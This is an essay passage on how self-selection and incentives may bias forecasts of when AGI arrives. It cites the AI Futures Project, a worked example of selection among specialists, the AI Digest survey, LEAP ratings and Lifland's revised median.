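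Independent forecasters have incentives too. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and a forecast of 2027 makes that case more urgent. Its forecasters are also known for a scenario set in that year. These incentives give readers a reason to check their work, but they don't explain why the group lengthened its timelines in 2025, which brought it mocking headlines.

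Self-selection may be a bigger problem than money. Sempere describes its effect on arguments about AI risk in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, and the same reasoning applies to short timelines. People who find an argument absurd usually move on to something else rather than spend years refuting it. The people who stay develop good answers to common objections, but the best objections may never get written.

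Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for AGI within five years, and 200 of them find it convincing. A quarter of those 200 (50 people) go on to study the subject, but only 1% of the other 800 (eight people) do. Then 86% of the specialists believe in short timelines, although 80% of the people who heard the case rejected it. The specialists' agreement would look like expert consensus but would be almost no evidence about whether the argument is good.

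Sempere, who is also a forecaster, quotes colleagues who point out that this objection would apply just as well to the early supporters of a strange scientific theory that later proved correct. Enthusiasts may still be right, although selection makes their agreement less informative.

The AI Digest survey offers a partial check. Its respondents came mostly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and most of them had fairly short timelines. If this selection made people exaggerate progress, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high. The forecasts were too high on one benchmark out of five and much too low on revenue. Any bias the respondents have must be in the step from those measures to AGI, which no one has yet been able to score.

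People without that background have also come to expect slightly more from AI. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on two occasions about nine months apart. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

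Correcting for selection bias can also go wrong. In 2021 Lifland allowed for the tendency of people who work on AI safety to have short timelines, and settled on a median of 2060. He was right about the bias, but within four years new evidence had led him to move his median to 2031.
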